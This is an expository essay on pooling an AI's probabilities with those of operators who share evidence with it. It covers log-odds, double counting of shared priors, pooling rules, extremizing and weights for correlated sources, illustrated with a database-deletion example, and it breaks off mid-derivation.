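# Double counting when an AI's probabilities are pooled with those of operators it has influenced

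## Pooling an AI's credences with its operators'

Opinion pooling combines several people's probabilities for one claim into a single probability. Statisticians and philosophers have worked on it since at least the 1960s, mostly with panels of human experts in mind. An AI that chooses its actions by expected value weighs each possible outcome by its probability, so it needs a probability for every claim that affects the outcome. One proposal is that it should pool its own probabilities with those of its operators, the people who deploy and supervise it. But operators may have formed their views partly by reading the AI's output, or may have learned their trade from the same books and websites that its developers used to train it. Both sets of probabilities then rest partly on the same evidence. A formula that treats them as independent double counts this shared evidence, giving it more weight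 than it would have if it were counted once.

Suppose an AI assistant maintains a company's servers and has to decide whether to delete an old database, which is safe if nobody uses it any more. The assistant puts the probability of that at 90% and writes up its reasons. The operator reads the report and says 88%. If the database is unused, deleting it gains the company 1 unit of value; if it is still in use, the company loses 20. Deletion therefore has positive expected value only if the probability that the database is unused exceeds 20/21, or about 95.2%. At 90% the assistant should leave the database alone, and the question is how much the operator's 88% should change that.

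Suppose an assistant deciding whether to act reports a probability of 90%, and its operator gives 88%. The correct pooled probability depends on where the 88% came from, which the assistant can't tell from the two numbers alone. If the operator worked from entirely separate evidence and both parties began from even chances, the pooled probability is 98.5%, and the assistant should go ahead. If the operator knew nothing beyond the assistant's report and subtracted two points out of general caution, the 88% adds no evidence and the answer stays at 90%. If the operator accepted everything in the report and then lowered the probability because they remembered a minor concern, the answer is 88%, because that figure already combines what both parties know.

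The operator's probability may be worth little, but one reason not to ignore it is that either party may hold evidence that the other lacks. The assistant can search every line of the company's code for references to the database, while the operator may remember that someone in the finance department opens it each April. Forecasting offers some evidence that such differences matter. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie et al., 2025) tested a system built on large language models on 1,610 questions from a prediction market, where the going price serves as the traders' joint probability. The system was slightly less accurate than the market, but a mixture of the two was more accurate than the market alone. However, the traders were not supervising the system and had no report from it to read before they traded, so theirs is an easier case than the operator's.

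Ideally, the AI and its operators would exchange evidence instead of probabilities, but often they cannot. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) points out that people often learn an opinion without hearing the evidence behind it. An operator who has spent ten years looking at databases may sense that "this one looks dead" without being able to list the reasons.

### Credences, odds and likelihood ratios

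A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. A prior is the credence someone has before considering the evidence in question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* connects credences to action through betting: someone whose credence in a claim is 0.9 can accept paying up to $90 for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true. Deleting the database is also a bet, but with much worse stakes.

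The effect of evidence on a credence is easiest to follow in odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, p/(1−p), so 90% is odds of 9 and 88% is odds of about 7.33. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Bayes' theorem, in the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives for odds, then amounts to one multiplication:

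odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum. The log-odds of a claim are the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), which is 0 at even chances, positive above and negative below. I. J. Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, gives the rule as "initial log-odds plus weight of evidence = final log-odds", where the weight of evidence is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Good had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, where the team measured evidence in tenths of a unit that Turing named the ban. A tenth of a ban is a likelihood ratio of about 5/4, and Good thought it was roughly the smallest weight of evidence that human judgment can perceive. The step from odds of 7.33 to odds of 9 is a little smaller than that, so it would be a mistake to read much into the two points by which the operator falls short of the AI.

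*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of patients. A physician and an AI each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who do not. They draw on different evidence, the physician on bedside observations and the AI on laboratory tests and patterns in past records. A flag from either has a likelihood ratio of 70, so it adds 4.25 to the log-odds.

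| | Log-odds | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|
| Before any flag | −6.91 | 0.1% |
| After the physician's flag | −2.66 | 6.5% |
| After the AI's flag as well | +1.59 | 83.1% |

Both flags add the same amount on the log-odds scale, but the first raises the probability by about six percentage points and the second by more than seventy. Neither party's flag alone could justify a risky treatment, but the two together might. Amin and colleagues contrast this with the opposite case, in which the AI summarises an X-ray that the expert has already read and so adds almost nothing. If the AI's flag merely repeated the physician's, the correct probability after both would still be 6.5%. Someone who treated the second flag as fresh evidence would overestimate it by a factor of almost thirteen.

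The 98.5% for the database comes from the same sum. If the starting chances are even, the AI's evidence is worth 2.20 and the operator's 1.99, for a total of 4.19. But suppose both parties know that about 80% of databases this old turn out to be unused, which is log-odds of 1.39. This shared prior then accounts for most of the log-odds behind both the 90% and the 88%, and the evidence particular to this database is worth only 0.81 from the AI and 0.61 from the operator. Counting the prior once gives 2.80, or 94.3%, just under the threshold for deletion. So even if the two had wholly separate evidence about this database, the assistant would be wrong to add their log-odds directly, because that would count the base rate twice.

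### Conditional independence and plain correlation

The sum is valid only under a condition. Good requires the two pieces of evidence to be independent given the hypothesis, and independent again given its negation. Applied to sources, this is conditional independence: once the true answer is fixed, one source's report carries no further information about the other's. For the database, the likelihood ratio that the assistant needs is

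P(operator says 88% | AI said 90%, database unused) ÷ P(operator says 88% | AI said 90%, database in use)

Under conditional independence, the AI's 90% changes neither the numerator nor the denominator of this fraction, so the assistant can judge the operator's number by the operator's own record. If the operator just subtracts two points from whatever the report says, the 88% would follow the 90% whether or not anyone uses the database. The ratio is then 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the operator's number adds nothing.

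None of this requires the two sources to be uncorrelated. Competent sources are nearly always correlated because they track the same truth. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) illustrate this with jurors in *Independent Opinions?*. If one competent juror thinks the defendant is guilty, the defendant is more likely to be guilty, so the next competent juror is more likely to think so too. This correlation is desirable and can arise even when each juror reasons alone.

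Two forecasters can agree often without sharing any evidence. Suppose they answer yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer yes, and each is right 90% of the time whichever answer is true. If they work from separate evidence, they will agree on 82% of the questions, with both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. When the first says yes, the chance that the second does rises from 50% to 82%. Yet among the questions whose true answer is yes, the second says yes 90% of the time no matter what the first said. Shared errors are a better guide than agreement to whether the forecasters' evidence is separate. With separate evidence, they are both wrong on one question in a hundred, but if one copies the other, they are both wrong on one in ten. Making that comparison takes many questions whose answers have since become known.

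Conditional independence fails when the sources have some common cause besides the truth. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of sunshine making jurors lenient, which would correlate their verdicts even among defendants who are all innocent. Evidence that the truth produces, such as fingerprints and witness reports, can also correlate verdicts, because a misleading piece of evidence misleads every juror who relies on it.

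Independence can fail partially. In an example from *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025), two friends each tell a listener that a storm is coming. Each is passing on a weather report, and both the friends and the reports can be wrong. The first friend raises the listener's credence from 50% to 68%. The second raises it to 82% if the friends read different reports, but only to 76% if they read the same one. The second friend still adds something when the report is the same, because a second reading makes it more likely that the report did predict a storm. In log-odds, the second friend then adds a little over half as much as with a separate report. An operator who rechecks the AI's evidence, rather than its conclusion, could be useful in the same limited way.

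*Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) discusses a case from the philosopher David Christensen, in which a doctor is 97% confident of a drug dosage and a colleague arrives at 96%. The colleague's figure is lower, but it should still make the doctor more confident, because a competent second person is more likely to end up so close if the dosage is right than if it is wrong. Easwaran and colleagues build a pooling rule that has this effect, and say that its simplest form is for people whose evidence is completely independent. Christensen's doctor does ask for an independent opinion. The 90% and 88% in the database case look similar to the doctors' figures, so it is easy to overlook that this operator had read the report first, which means the argument for greater confidence does not apply.

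In practice, researchers who combine human and machine predictions do assume that the two are independent. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) describes a method by Kerrigan and colleagues whose derivation makes this assumption. The method fits a model on one set of cases with known answers, then learns how people err from a second set of human predictions with known answers. Data in this form could not reveal dependence, because neither set records both the person's and the model's predictions for the same case.

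### Exposure and common origin

An operator's credence can come to depend on the AI's by two routes. One is exposure: the operator read the AI's output before answering. The other is common origin: the developers trained the model on text from which the operator also learned. Pilditch and colleagues draw a similar line for two doctors with the same diagnosis, who may have talked to each other or may have had similar training, and they warn that the same pattern of agreement can hide either. (The doctors may also have looked at the same test results. The assistant and the operator could likewise have opened the same log file, but a list of the files each had consulted would bring that to light.)

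Exposure happens at a particular time, so in principle the company can record or prevent it. The software can note whether the operator opened the report before entering a number, or withhold the report until they have entered one. If the operator has already been exposed, the company may be able to subtract the AI's contribution to their credence, given an estimate of how far the report moved them. In practice, an operator who never opened the report may still have heard its conclusion from a colleague, which an access log won't record. Pilditch and colleagues stress that people rarely know who else their sources have been talking to.

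An AI and an operator can also be influenced by the same source without any record of it. Suppose a widely copied guide to server maintenance says that a database with no connections in ninety days is almost certainly abandoned. The guide was in the model's training data, and the operator learned the same rule years ago. The assistant checks the connections to a database and gives a 90% probability that it is abandoned, though it holds tax records that one person opens once a year. The operator checks them too and arrives at 88%. The access log correctly shows that the operator never opened the assistant's report, but a formula that adds the two log-odds still counts the ninety-day rule twice. No procedure on the day could have prevented this, even withholding the report, because the operator was influenced before the model existed and could not list what they had learned if asked.

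Timing can sometimes separate the two routes after the fact. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compares the forecasting errors of language models with those of people on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Hardly any of those people could have consulted a chatbot before then, so exposure cannot explain any resemblance between their earlier errors and the models'. Common origin could explain it, and so could questions whose outcomes would have surprised anyone.

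## How each pooling rule counts shared evidence

The ninety-day rule affects both credences, whether the operator learned it from the assistant's report or from a guide they read years ago. Its weight in the pooled credence depends on the formula that combines the two. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, compare three kinds of formula and ask what evidence people would need to have for each to be correct.

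Linear pooling takes a weighted average of the sources' probabilities. Geometric pooling multiplies the probabilities that the sources give each possible answer, takes a root of the product, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Multiplicative pooling also multiplies the probabilities, but instead of taking a root, it divides the product by the prior once for every source after the first, then rescales.

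For a yes-or-no claim the last two are simpler on the log-odds scale. Let p₁ and p₂ be the AI's and the operator's credences, ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ the same credences in log-odds, and ℓ₀ the log-odds of their common prior. With equal weights, the rules are:

- linear: pooled probability = (p₁ + p₂) / 2
- geometric: pooled log-odds = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂) / 2
- multiplicative: pooled log-odds = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ − ℓ₀

With n sources, the last term of the multiplicative rule becomes (n − 1)ℓ₀.

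| Rule | AI 90%, operator 88% | AI 99%, operator 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 89.0% | 74.5% |
| Geometric | 89.0% | 90.9% |
| Multiplicative, prior 50% | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Multiplicative, prior 80% | 94.3% | 96.1% |

For the database, linear and geometric pooling give practically the same answer. They differ more when one source is nearly certain, because a small change in probability near 0 or 1 is a large change in log-odds. The second column also shows how much the multiplicative rule depends on the prior. If both parties began at 50%, an operator who is still at 50% adds no evidence, and the pooled probability stays at the AI's 99%. If they began at 80%, the same operator must have seen evidence against the claim.

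The case for linear pooling rests on two conditions that have little to do with evidence. Unanimity preservation requires that if everyone holds the same credences, the group holds them too. Eventwise independence requires that the pooled probability of an event depend only on the probabilities people give to that event. Dietrich and List report a theorem, due to Aczél and Wagner and to McConway, that only linear rules meet both conditions when there are more than two possible answers. The idea of the proof is that the pooled probability of "rain or snow" has to equal the pooled probability of rain plus that of snow, so a function from reports to pooled probabilities must turn sums into sums. Weighted sums are the only functions with values between 0 and 1 that do this, and unanimity makes the weights add up to 1.

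Eventwise independence is convenient because it lets a committee settle one question at a time. But it has no obvious connection to using people's evidence well, and Dietrich and List conclude that linear pooling can be defended as a fair procedure but not as a way of finding the truth. An AI that needs an accurate probability before deleting something has to use one of the other two rules.

### Identical evidence and private evidence

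The correct way to pool two identical probabilities depends on whether the forecasters share evidence. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2016), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, imagine a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random, and two forecasters each see a flip of it come up heads. Each should now give a probability of 2/3 that the coin has two heads. If they watched the same flip, the pooled probability should also be 2/3. If they watched different flips, it should be 4/5. Linear and geometric pooling give 2/3 in both cases, which is too low when the flips were different. Multiplicative pooling gives 4/5 in both, which counts the shared flip twice when both forecasters watched the same one.

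Dietrich and List base their argument on two extreme cases. In one, everybody has the same information and any disagreement comes from interpreting it differently. In the other, people share only a prior, which each has updated on private information. Unanimity preservation is compelling in the first case but a mistake in the second. If several climate experts have each moved from a low prior to 90% on separate evidence, the group's probability should be above 90%.

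Two further conditions concern what happens when new information arrives. In this example, the assistant is at 90%, the operator is at 50%, and their prior is 50%. A log file then turns up whose contents are four times as likely if the database is unused as if it is in use. The table gives the pooled credence for three orders of events.

| Rule | Pool first, then update on the file | Both read the file, then pool | Only the operator reads it, then pool |
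|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 90.3% | 88.6% | 85.0% |
| Geometric | 92.3% | 92.3% | 85.7% |
| Multiplicative | 97.3% | 99.3% | 97.3% |

External Bayesianity requires the first two columns to agree. If everyone receives the same information, updating on it before pooling should give the same result as updating on it afterward. Geometric pooling meets this condition because the file adds 1.39 to each party's log-odds, which raises their average by 1.39 too. In general, new information multiplies each person's credences by the same likelihood, and geometric pooling raises that likelihood to the power of each person's weight. Since the weights sum to 1, the likelihood appears in the product exactly once. Linear pooling fails the condition, and so does multiplicative pooling, which here counts the file twice.

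Individualwise Bayesianity requires the pooled result to be the same whether one person learns something before pooling or the whole group learns it afterwards, so the first and third columns should agree. Multiplicative pooling meets this requirement, because multiplying one of the credences by the likelihood has the same effect as multiplying their product by it. Geometric pooling does not, because the operator's log-odds count for half of the average, which gives the file only half its weight.

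Dietrich and List prove that no other rule passes this second test. They start with everyone spreading their credence evenly over the possible answers, so the rule returns some fixed set of probabilities. Each person's actual credences can be treated as the result of updating that even spread on a suitable piece of evidence. By the condition, each such update multiplies the pooled result by that person's credences, and once everyone has updated, the result is the fixed probabilities times the product of everyone's credences. Geometric pooling satisfies unanimity preservation and external Bayesianity, but so do some variants whose weights depend on the credences, and Dietrich and List are not convinced by the extra conditions that rule out these variants.

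A rule that fails the condition appropriate to its situation can be manipulated through timing. Under the multiplicative rule, someone who wanted the database deleted could send the log file to both parties before they report, and get a pooled probability of 99.3% instead of 97.3%. However, 99.3% would be correct if the assistant and the operator had each read a different file of the same strength. Dietrich and List therefore drop external Bayesianity when all the evidence is private, because when everyone updates by a factor of four in that case, the updates come from several discoveries rather than one.

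An AI and its operators rarely fit either description. The operator has read the assistant's report but also remembers the colleague in finance, and the assistant has searched files that the report does not mention. Dietrich and List mostly set such mixtures aside, but they say at the end that neither rule is justified when some members of a group share evidence that others lack, or when people's private evidence is correlated. The first problem arises when only one of two operators has read the report. The ninety-day rule, which a person and a model learned separately, is close to the second.

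### The prior is shared evidence too

Directly adding log-odds counts any common prior twice, as with the 80% base rate for old databases. If a claim has a prior of 0.1 and two sources have each reached 0.3 on separate evidence, the pooled credence should be above 0.3, because both sources have seen evidence that favours the claim.

Adding the log-odds directly gives the opposite result. Each source's credence of 0.3 is −0.85 in log-odds, so the sum is −1.69, a pooled credence of 0.155. Someone who stopped there would conclude from two favourable reports that the claim was probably false. But the sum counts the prior twice. The prior of 0.1 is −2.20 in log-odds, so each source's own evidence added 1.35. Subtracting the extra copy of the prior gives +0.50, or a credence of 0.62.

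Dietrich (2004), in *Opinion pooling under asymmetric information*, describes the correction in just these terms: the prior information "comes in" n times and has to be "taken out" n − 1 times. The effect can be large. If two people with separate evidence are both at 75%, the pooled credence depends on the prior as follows:

| Common prior | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
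| Pooled credence | 98.8% | 96.4% | 90% | 75% | 50% |

A higher prior lowers the answer because the two reports stay fixed at 75% along the row. With a prior of 10%, both people must have found strong evidence for the claim, while with a prior of 90%, both must have found evidence against it.

The prior in this formula need not be a base rate, or anything that anyone believed at an earlier time. In Dietrich (2008), in *Bayesian Group Belief*, it is the credence that the evidence common to the whole group would support. For two sources, any evidence that is not private to one of them is common to both, so a single subtraction is enough as long as the private parts are conditionally independent. (Larger groups need a longer, recursive calculation.)

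This formula covers all three explanations of the operator's 88%. The pooled credence is 98.5% if the common evidence supports 50%, 90% if it supports 88%, and 88% if it supports 90%. Deletion is worthwhile only if the common evidence supports less than about 77%. Nobody in the company has reported what credence the common evidence supports. The assistant and the operator each form a credence on everything they know, and neither has a separate one for the evidence they share.

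### Adding and averaging go wrong in different ways

The rules can be compared by splitting each source's log-odds into a shared part s, which includes the prior, and a private part. The AI's log-odds are then s + a, the operator's are s + b, and the correct pooled log-odds are s + a + b. The last column uses the claim with the prior of 0.1, where s is −2.20 and both private parts are +1.35.

| Method | Weight on shared part | Weight on each private part | Pooled credence |
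|---|---|---|---|
| Adding log-odds, nothing subtracted | 2 | 1 | 15.5% |
| Averaging log-odds | 1 | ½ | 30% |
| Counting everything once | 1 | 1 | 62% |

With two sources, adding and averaging both give shared evidence twice the weight of each source's private evidence. With ten, the ratio would be ten to one. Adding counts the private evidence correctly but the shared evidence twice, so the result tends to be overconfident. Averaging correctly counts the shared evidence once but halves the private evidence, so the result is usually too cautious.

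When shared and private evidence point the same way, adding overstates the combined evidence and averaging understates it. If the 90% and the 88% share an 80% base rate, adding gives 98.5%, averaging gives 89.0% and the correct figure is 94.3%. When shared and private evidence point in opposite directions, as in the table, both methods err in the direction of the shared evidence and can leave the pooled credence on the wrong side of 50%. An AI that averages is therefore not always the more cautious one. If the shared evidence suggests that an action is safe and the private evidence suggests that it isn't, averaging gives too little weight to the private evidence of danger.

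Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, find the same halving when two people estimate how often a coin lands heads. One sees 70 heads in 100 flips and the other sees 30 in a separate 100. If they pool their credences over the coin's possible biases geometrically, the result is what one person would believe after seeing 50 heads in 100 flips. The proportion is right, but the pooled credences reflect only as much evidence as 100 flips, although the two people saw 200 in total.

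Pettigrew and Weisberg still see a reason to accept this loss, since people often pool with the same partner more than once. In their example, two people each flip a coin once, pool, then flip and pool again. One sees a head and then a tail, and the other sees two tails. If they multiply their credences each time, both sets of credences already include the first round's flips when the second round starts, so multiplying again counts those flips twice. The final credences fit two heads in six flips, although there was only one head in four. Taking the geometric average each time keeps the proportion of heads at one in four, but makes the sample look half its real size.

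This matters for any AI that consults its operator repeatedly. Suppose the assistant asks about the database on Monday, adopts the pooled credence, tells the operator what it is, and asks again on Friday. By then, the two already share all of Monday's evidence. If the assistant still subtracts only the original prior, its confidence will rise each time it asks, even if nobody has looked at the database in between.

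### Extremizing

Averages are often too cautious, so forecasting researchers commonly push them away from 50%, a step known as extremizing. On the log-odds scale, they can do this by multiplying the average by a number greater than 1. For two sources, doubling the average gives the sum of their log-odds, so extremizing by a factor of two is the same as multiplicative pooling with an even prior. Both are correct when the two forecasts rest entirely on private evidence. If the forecasters used the same evidence, the average needs no adjustment.

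Satopää and colleagues work out how the right factor depends on the overlap. They treat the evidence about an event as a large pool of small items, some favourable and some unfavourable, and each forecaster sees part of the pool. Take two forecasters who each see a fifth of it. According to their formula, the average should be multiplied by 2.31 if the two have seen entirely different items, by 1.39 if half of what each has seen is common to both, and by 1 if they have seen the same ones. (The average here is on the probit scale, which is based on the normal distribution and behaves much like log-odds.)

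Satopää's *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* compares two well-known crowds that differed in how much evidence their members shared. At a country fair in 1906, 787 people who had all looked at the same ox guessed its weight, and their average was one pound below the true 1,198 pounds. The Good Judgment Project, by contrast, collected thousands of forecasts about events such as military conflicts and changes of leadership, about which one person may know much that another does not. The plain average of those forecasts was underconfident, and moving it further from 50% made it clearly more accurate.

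An operator who gives a credence after reading the AI's report is in some ways more like someone in a crowd guessing the weight of an ox they can all see than like a forecaster in a tournament. An extremizing factor taken from a tournament suits the AI and its operators only to the extent that they resemble the tournament's forecasters. A developer who applied it to them would amplify evidence that they share as though it were independent.

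In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) extremize away from the prior instead of 50%. In the example with a prior of 0.1 and two credences of 0.3, pushing the average away from 50% would lower it, although both sources found evidence in favour of the claim, while pushing it away from 0.1 raises it. They prove that, when the prior is known and experts' information has diminishing returns, so that each further expert tends to add less, extremizing by the right factor gives a substantially better guarantee than plain averaging. The factor approaches √3, or about 1.73, as the number of experts grows. But they also construct two situations that look identical to whoever is combining the forecasts, even though the best policy is not to extremize in one and to extremize a lot in the other.

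### Do averages overcount shared evidence?

Researchers agree that averages often waste information, but they explain the fault differently. Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, attribute it to shared information, which correlates people's errors, and propose a way of asking questions that separates shared from private information. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, likewise notes that shared information can bias the simple average even when the crowd is large and skilled. Satopää calls the idea that averages count shared information too many times "not an entirely accurate explanation".

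In a simple version of Satopää's counterexample, two experts predict a number that depends on three independent quantities with mean zero and equal variance. Both experts know the first quantity, and each also knows a different one of the other two. Each predicts the sum of the two quantities they know, but the best possible prediction is the sum of all three. The average of their predictions correctly counts the shared quantity once, but it includes only half of each private quantity.

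The best equal weighting of the two predictions multiplies each by 2/3 and adds them. This gives the shared quantity a weight of 4/3, which is too much, and each private quantity a weight of 2/3, which is too little. The mean squared distance from the ideal prediction is then a third smaller than for the plain average. Deliberately overcounting shared evidence can therefore improve the pooled prediction, because any weight given to a prediction applies to both its shared and private parts. For the same reason, giving more weight to the better-informed source does not remove the problem.

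Palley and Soll consider a different kind of evidence in one of their models, where judges estimate a single unknown quantity from a common prior, a noisy signal they all see, and noisy private signals. If all the signals are equally precise and the prior is too weak to matter, each of two judges will report the mean of the shared signal and one private signal. Averaging the reports does overweight the shared signal in this case, giving it a weight of 1/2 and each private signal 1/4, when all three should get 1/3. Adding judges makes the imbalance worse, because the shared signal keeps its weight of 1/2 however many private signals there are, and half of any error in it remains in the average.

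The two accounts are compatible because, in both models, the average gives the shared evidence twice the weight of a private item. When the weights must sum to 1, as in estimating a quantity from noisy signals, the shared evidence gets too much weight and the private evidence too little. When an AI and an operator average their log-odds, the weights need not sum to 1, and Satopää's description is more accurate because the average counts the shared evidence once and the private evidence at half weight. Palley and Satopää (2023) later wrote in *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem* that the simple average overemphasizes the common component at the expense of private information, which is true whether or not the weights must sum to 1.

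Satopää also proves a more general result for forecasters who sometimes disagree and who are calibrated, meaning that events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time. If each has a finite amount of information, no rule that always lands strictly between the highest and lowest forecasts can make full use of what the forecasts reveal. This applies to medians and geometric pooling as well as ordinary averages. The database case is consistent with this, since the correct answer was 98.5%, 90% or 88%, depending on what the operator knew, and none of these lies strictly between the two reports.

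The proof assumes that forecasters use their information without error, but Satopää notes that real forecasts also differ because people make mistakes. Averaging reduces these mistakes because one person's overestimate offsets another's underestimate, whereas a rule that treats every difference as information amplifies them. The operator whose estimate was two points below the assistant's might have half remembered a real problem, in which case the difference is evidence and averaging discards part of it. But the operator might just have been feeling cautious, and then averaging halves the noise.

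## Supra-Bayesian pooling of correlated sources

The operator's two-point difference from the assistant might be evidence or noise, and a fixed formula cannot distinguish the two. Supra-Bayesian pooling addresses this by treating the reports as data. The decision maker works out how likely the sources were to give these reports if the claim is true, and how likely if it is false, then updates by Bayes' rule. Any dependence between the sources enters through those two likelihoods.

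### Reports as data

Suppose a company has kept the assistant's and the operator's reports on 200 old databases, of which 100 turned out to be unused and 100 in use. For simplicity, each report is either high or low. Each party gave a high report on 90 of the unused databases and 10 of those in use. The table shows how many databases received each pair of reports.

| Reports | Unused (of 100) | In use (of 100) | Likelihood ratio |
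|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | 87 | 7 | 12.4 |
| Only the assistant's high | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Only the operator's high | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Both low | 7 | 87 | 0.08 |

The decision maker pools a new pair of reports by multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio in the matching row. A high report from one party alone has a ratio of 9, which raises a prior probability of 50% to 90%. If the two parties' reports were conditionally independent, a pair of high reports would have a ratio of 81, and the pooled probability would be 98.8%. In the company's records, the ratio is 12.4 and the pooled probability is 92.6%, because the operator tends to be wrong about the same databases as the assistant.

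Real credences take many values, and a table with a row for every pair of percentages would need far more cases than any company has. Researchers therefore replace the table with a formula for the joint distribution of the reports, usually a normal distribution that includes their correlation.

An AI that pools its own credence with its operator's is both the decision maker and one of the sources. Kahn (2004), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, separates these roles. The prior represents the background information that everyone shares, and a decision maker who also has private knowledge enters their own credence as one more report. So if the AI and its operator both know that 80% of old databases are unused, and the AI is 90% confident that a particular one is unused, it should use 80% as its prior and treat its own 90% as part of the data.

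The method goes back to decision analysts of the 1970s. In *Decision Analysis Expert Use* (1974), Morris presented it as the first theory of using experts that was fully consistent with the Bayesian view of probability. In *Combining Expert Judgments* (1977), Morris showed that a decision maker who consults one calibrated expert should multiply the expert's probabilities by their own prior and rescale. He also proved that a single composite distribution can represent the joint information in a panel's reports, and that the decision maker should treat this distribution as the report of one calibrated expert. In *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* (1981), Winkler built a model that explicitly allows the sources to depend on each other, and found that when the distributions are normal, the pooled result is "quite sensitive to the degree of dependence".

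### Correlated errors and negative weights

This sensitivity is easiest to see when the sources estimate a quantity. Suppose the AI and the operator each estimate how many hours it would take to restore the database from a backup. Neither tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are normally distributed, with standard deviations σ_A for the AI and σ_H for the human, and a correlation of ρ. If the prior is too weak to matter, the best estimate is a weighted average of the two, with weights that sum to 1:

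- human's weight = (σ_A² − ρσ_Hσ_A) / D
- AI's weight = (σ_H² − ρσ_Hσ_A) / D
- where D = σ_H² + σ_A² − 2ρσ_Hσ_A

With no correlation, each source's weight is proportional to the other's error variance, so the more accurate source gets more weight. A positive correlation subtracts the same amount from the numerators of both weights, which lowers the less accurate source's weight because its numerator is smaller. If the human's errors have a standard deviation of 2 hours, the AI's have 1 hour and the correlation is 0.6, the human's weight is (1 − 1.2)/2.6, or about −0.08, and the AI's is about 1.08.

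If the AI estimates 10 hours and the operator estimates 14, the best estimate is about 9.7 hours, which is lower than either. Without the AI's figure, the operator's 14 would be the best estimate available. But when the AI's estimate is an hour too high, the operator's is on average 1.2 hours too high. An operator's estimate above the AI's is therefore a sign that both are too high, so it is best to lower the AI's figure slightly.

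The human's weight turns negative when the correlation exceeds σ_A/σ_H, which is 0.5 here. If an operator copied the AI's estimate and added some random error of their own, the correlation would equal σ_A/σ_H, and the operator's weight would be zero because their estimate would add no information to the AI's. The weight is negative only if the operator exaggerates the AI's errors, perhaps by relying more heavily than the AI does on the same faulty assumption.

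| Correlation ρ | Human's weight | AI's weight | Typical error of the pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.89 hours |
| 0.3 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.98 hours |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 hours |
| 0.6 | −0.08 | 1.08 | 0.99 hours |
| 0.9 | −0.57 | 1.57 | 0.74 hours |

The last row, where a highly correlated operator seems to help more than an independent one, depends on knowing the correlation. If a developer assumed 0.9 when the true figure was 0.3, the pooled estimate would have a typical error (standard deviation) of 1.64 hours, much worse than the AI alone. At a correlation of 0.6, replacing the negative weight with zero would raise the typical error by less than 1%, so a cautious developer could do that with almost no loss of accuracy.

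### How many independent sources a group is worth

Correlation also limits what a company can gain by asking more people. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of dependent sources gives as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. When all the sources are equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation, the number is simple to work out. The average of n such sources has an error variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, while the average of k independent sources has a variance of σ²/k. These are equal when

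k = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Suppose the company asks ten operators who all learned from the same guide, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. Together they provide as much information as 10/3.7, or 2.7, independent operators. The second operator adds 0.54 and the tenth adds only 0.06. A hundred operators would be equivalent to 3.3 independent ones, and the limit for any number of operators is 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, or 3.33. Clemen and Winkler call the upper bounds "remarkably low". With a correlation of 0.6, the limit is 1.67.

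In Kahn's model, experts report probabilities, and their log-odds, measured from the prior, follow a normal distribution whose mean depends on whether the claim is true. If n experts are calibrated, equally accurate and equally correlated, the pool gives each one's log-odds a weight of 1/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation that remains once the true answer is fixed, so the weights again add up to the equivalent number of independent experts. From an even prior, two calibrated experts at 70% and 80% pool to 90% if they are independent and to 76% if their correlation is 0.95. Kahn also corrects for overconfidence by multiplying each weight by a calibration coefficient. A coefficient of 0.9 lowers the independent pair's pooled probability to 88%.

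### Weights for an AI and an operator with overlapping evidence

Few people could say whether the correlation between their log-odds and an AI's is 0.3 or 0.6. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) express it in terms of evidence instead, in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. In their model, the evidence on a yes-or-no question consists of many cues. For the database, one cue might be the date of the last connection and another the name of the person who created it. The cues are conditionally independent and equally informative, and both parties interpret them correctly. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the human already holds.

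Each cue has a weight of evidence that varies from case to case, with a variance of 2θ and a mean of θ if the claim is true or −θ if it is false, where θ is positive. Starting from an even prior, a party's log-odds are the sum of the weights of the cues they hold. Kong and colleagues call θ times the number of cues a party holds its capability, written τ_H for the human and τ_A for the AI. The human's log-odds have a mean of τ_H or −τ_H and a variance of 2τ_H, and likewise for the AI. The shared cues add the same amounts to both sums, which gives the two log-odds a covariance of 2λτ_A.

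Bayes' rule turns these into weights. For two normal distributions with the same covariances and different means, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is a weighted sum of the reports, and the weights w_H and w_A satisfy two equations:

- w_A + λw_H = 1
- w_H + (λτ_A/τ_H)w_A = 1

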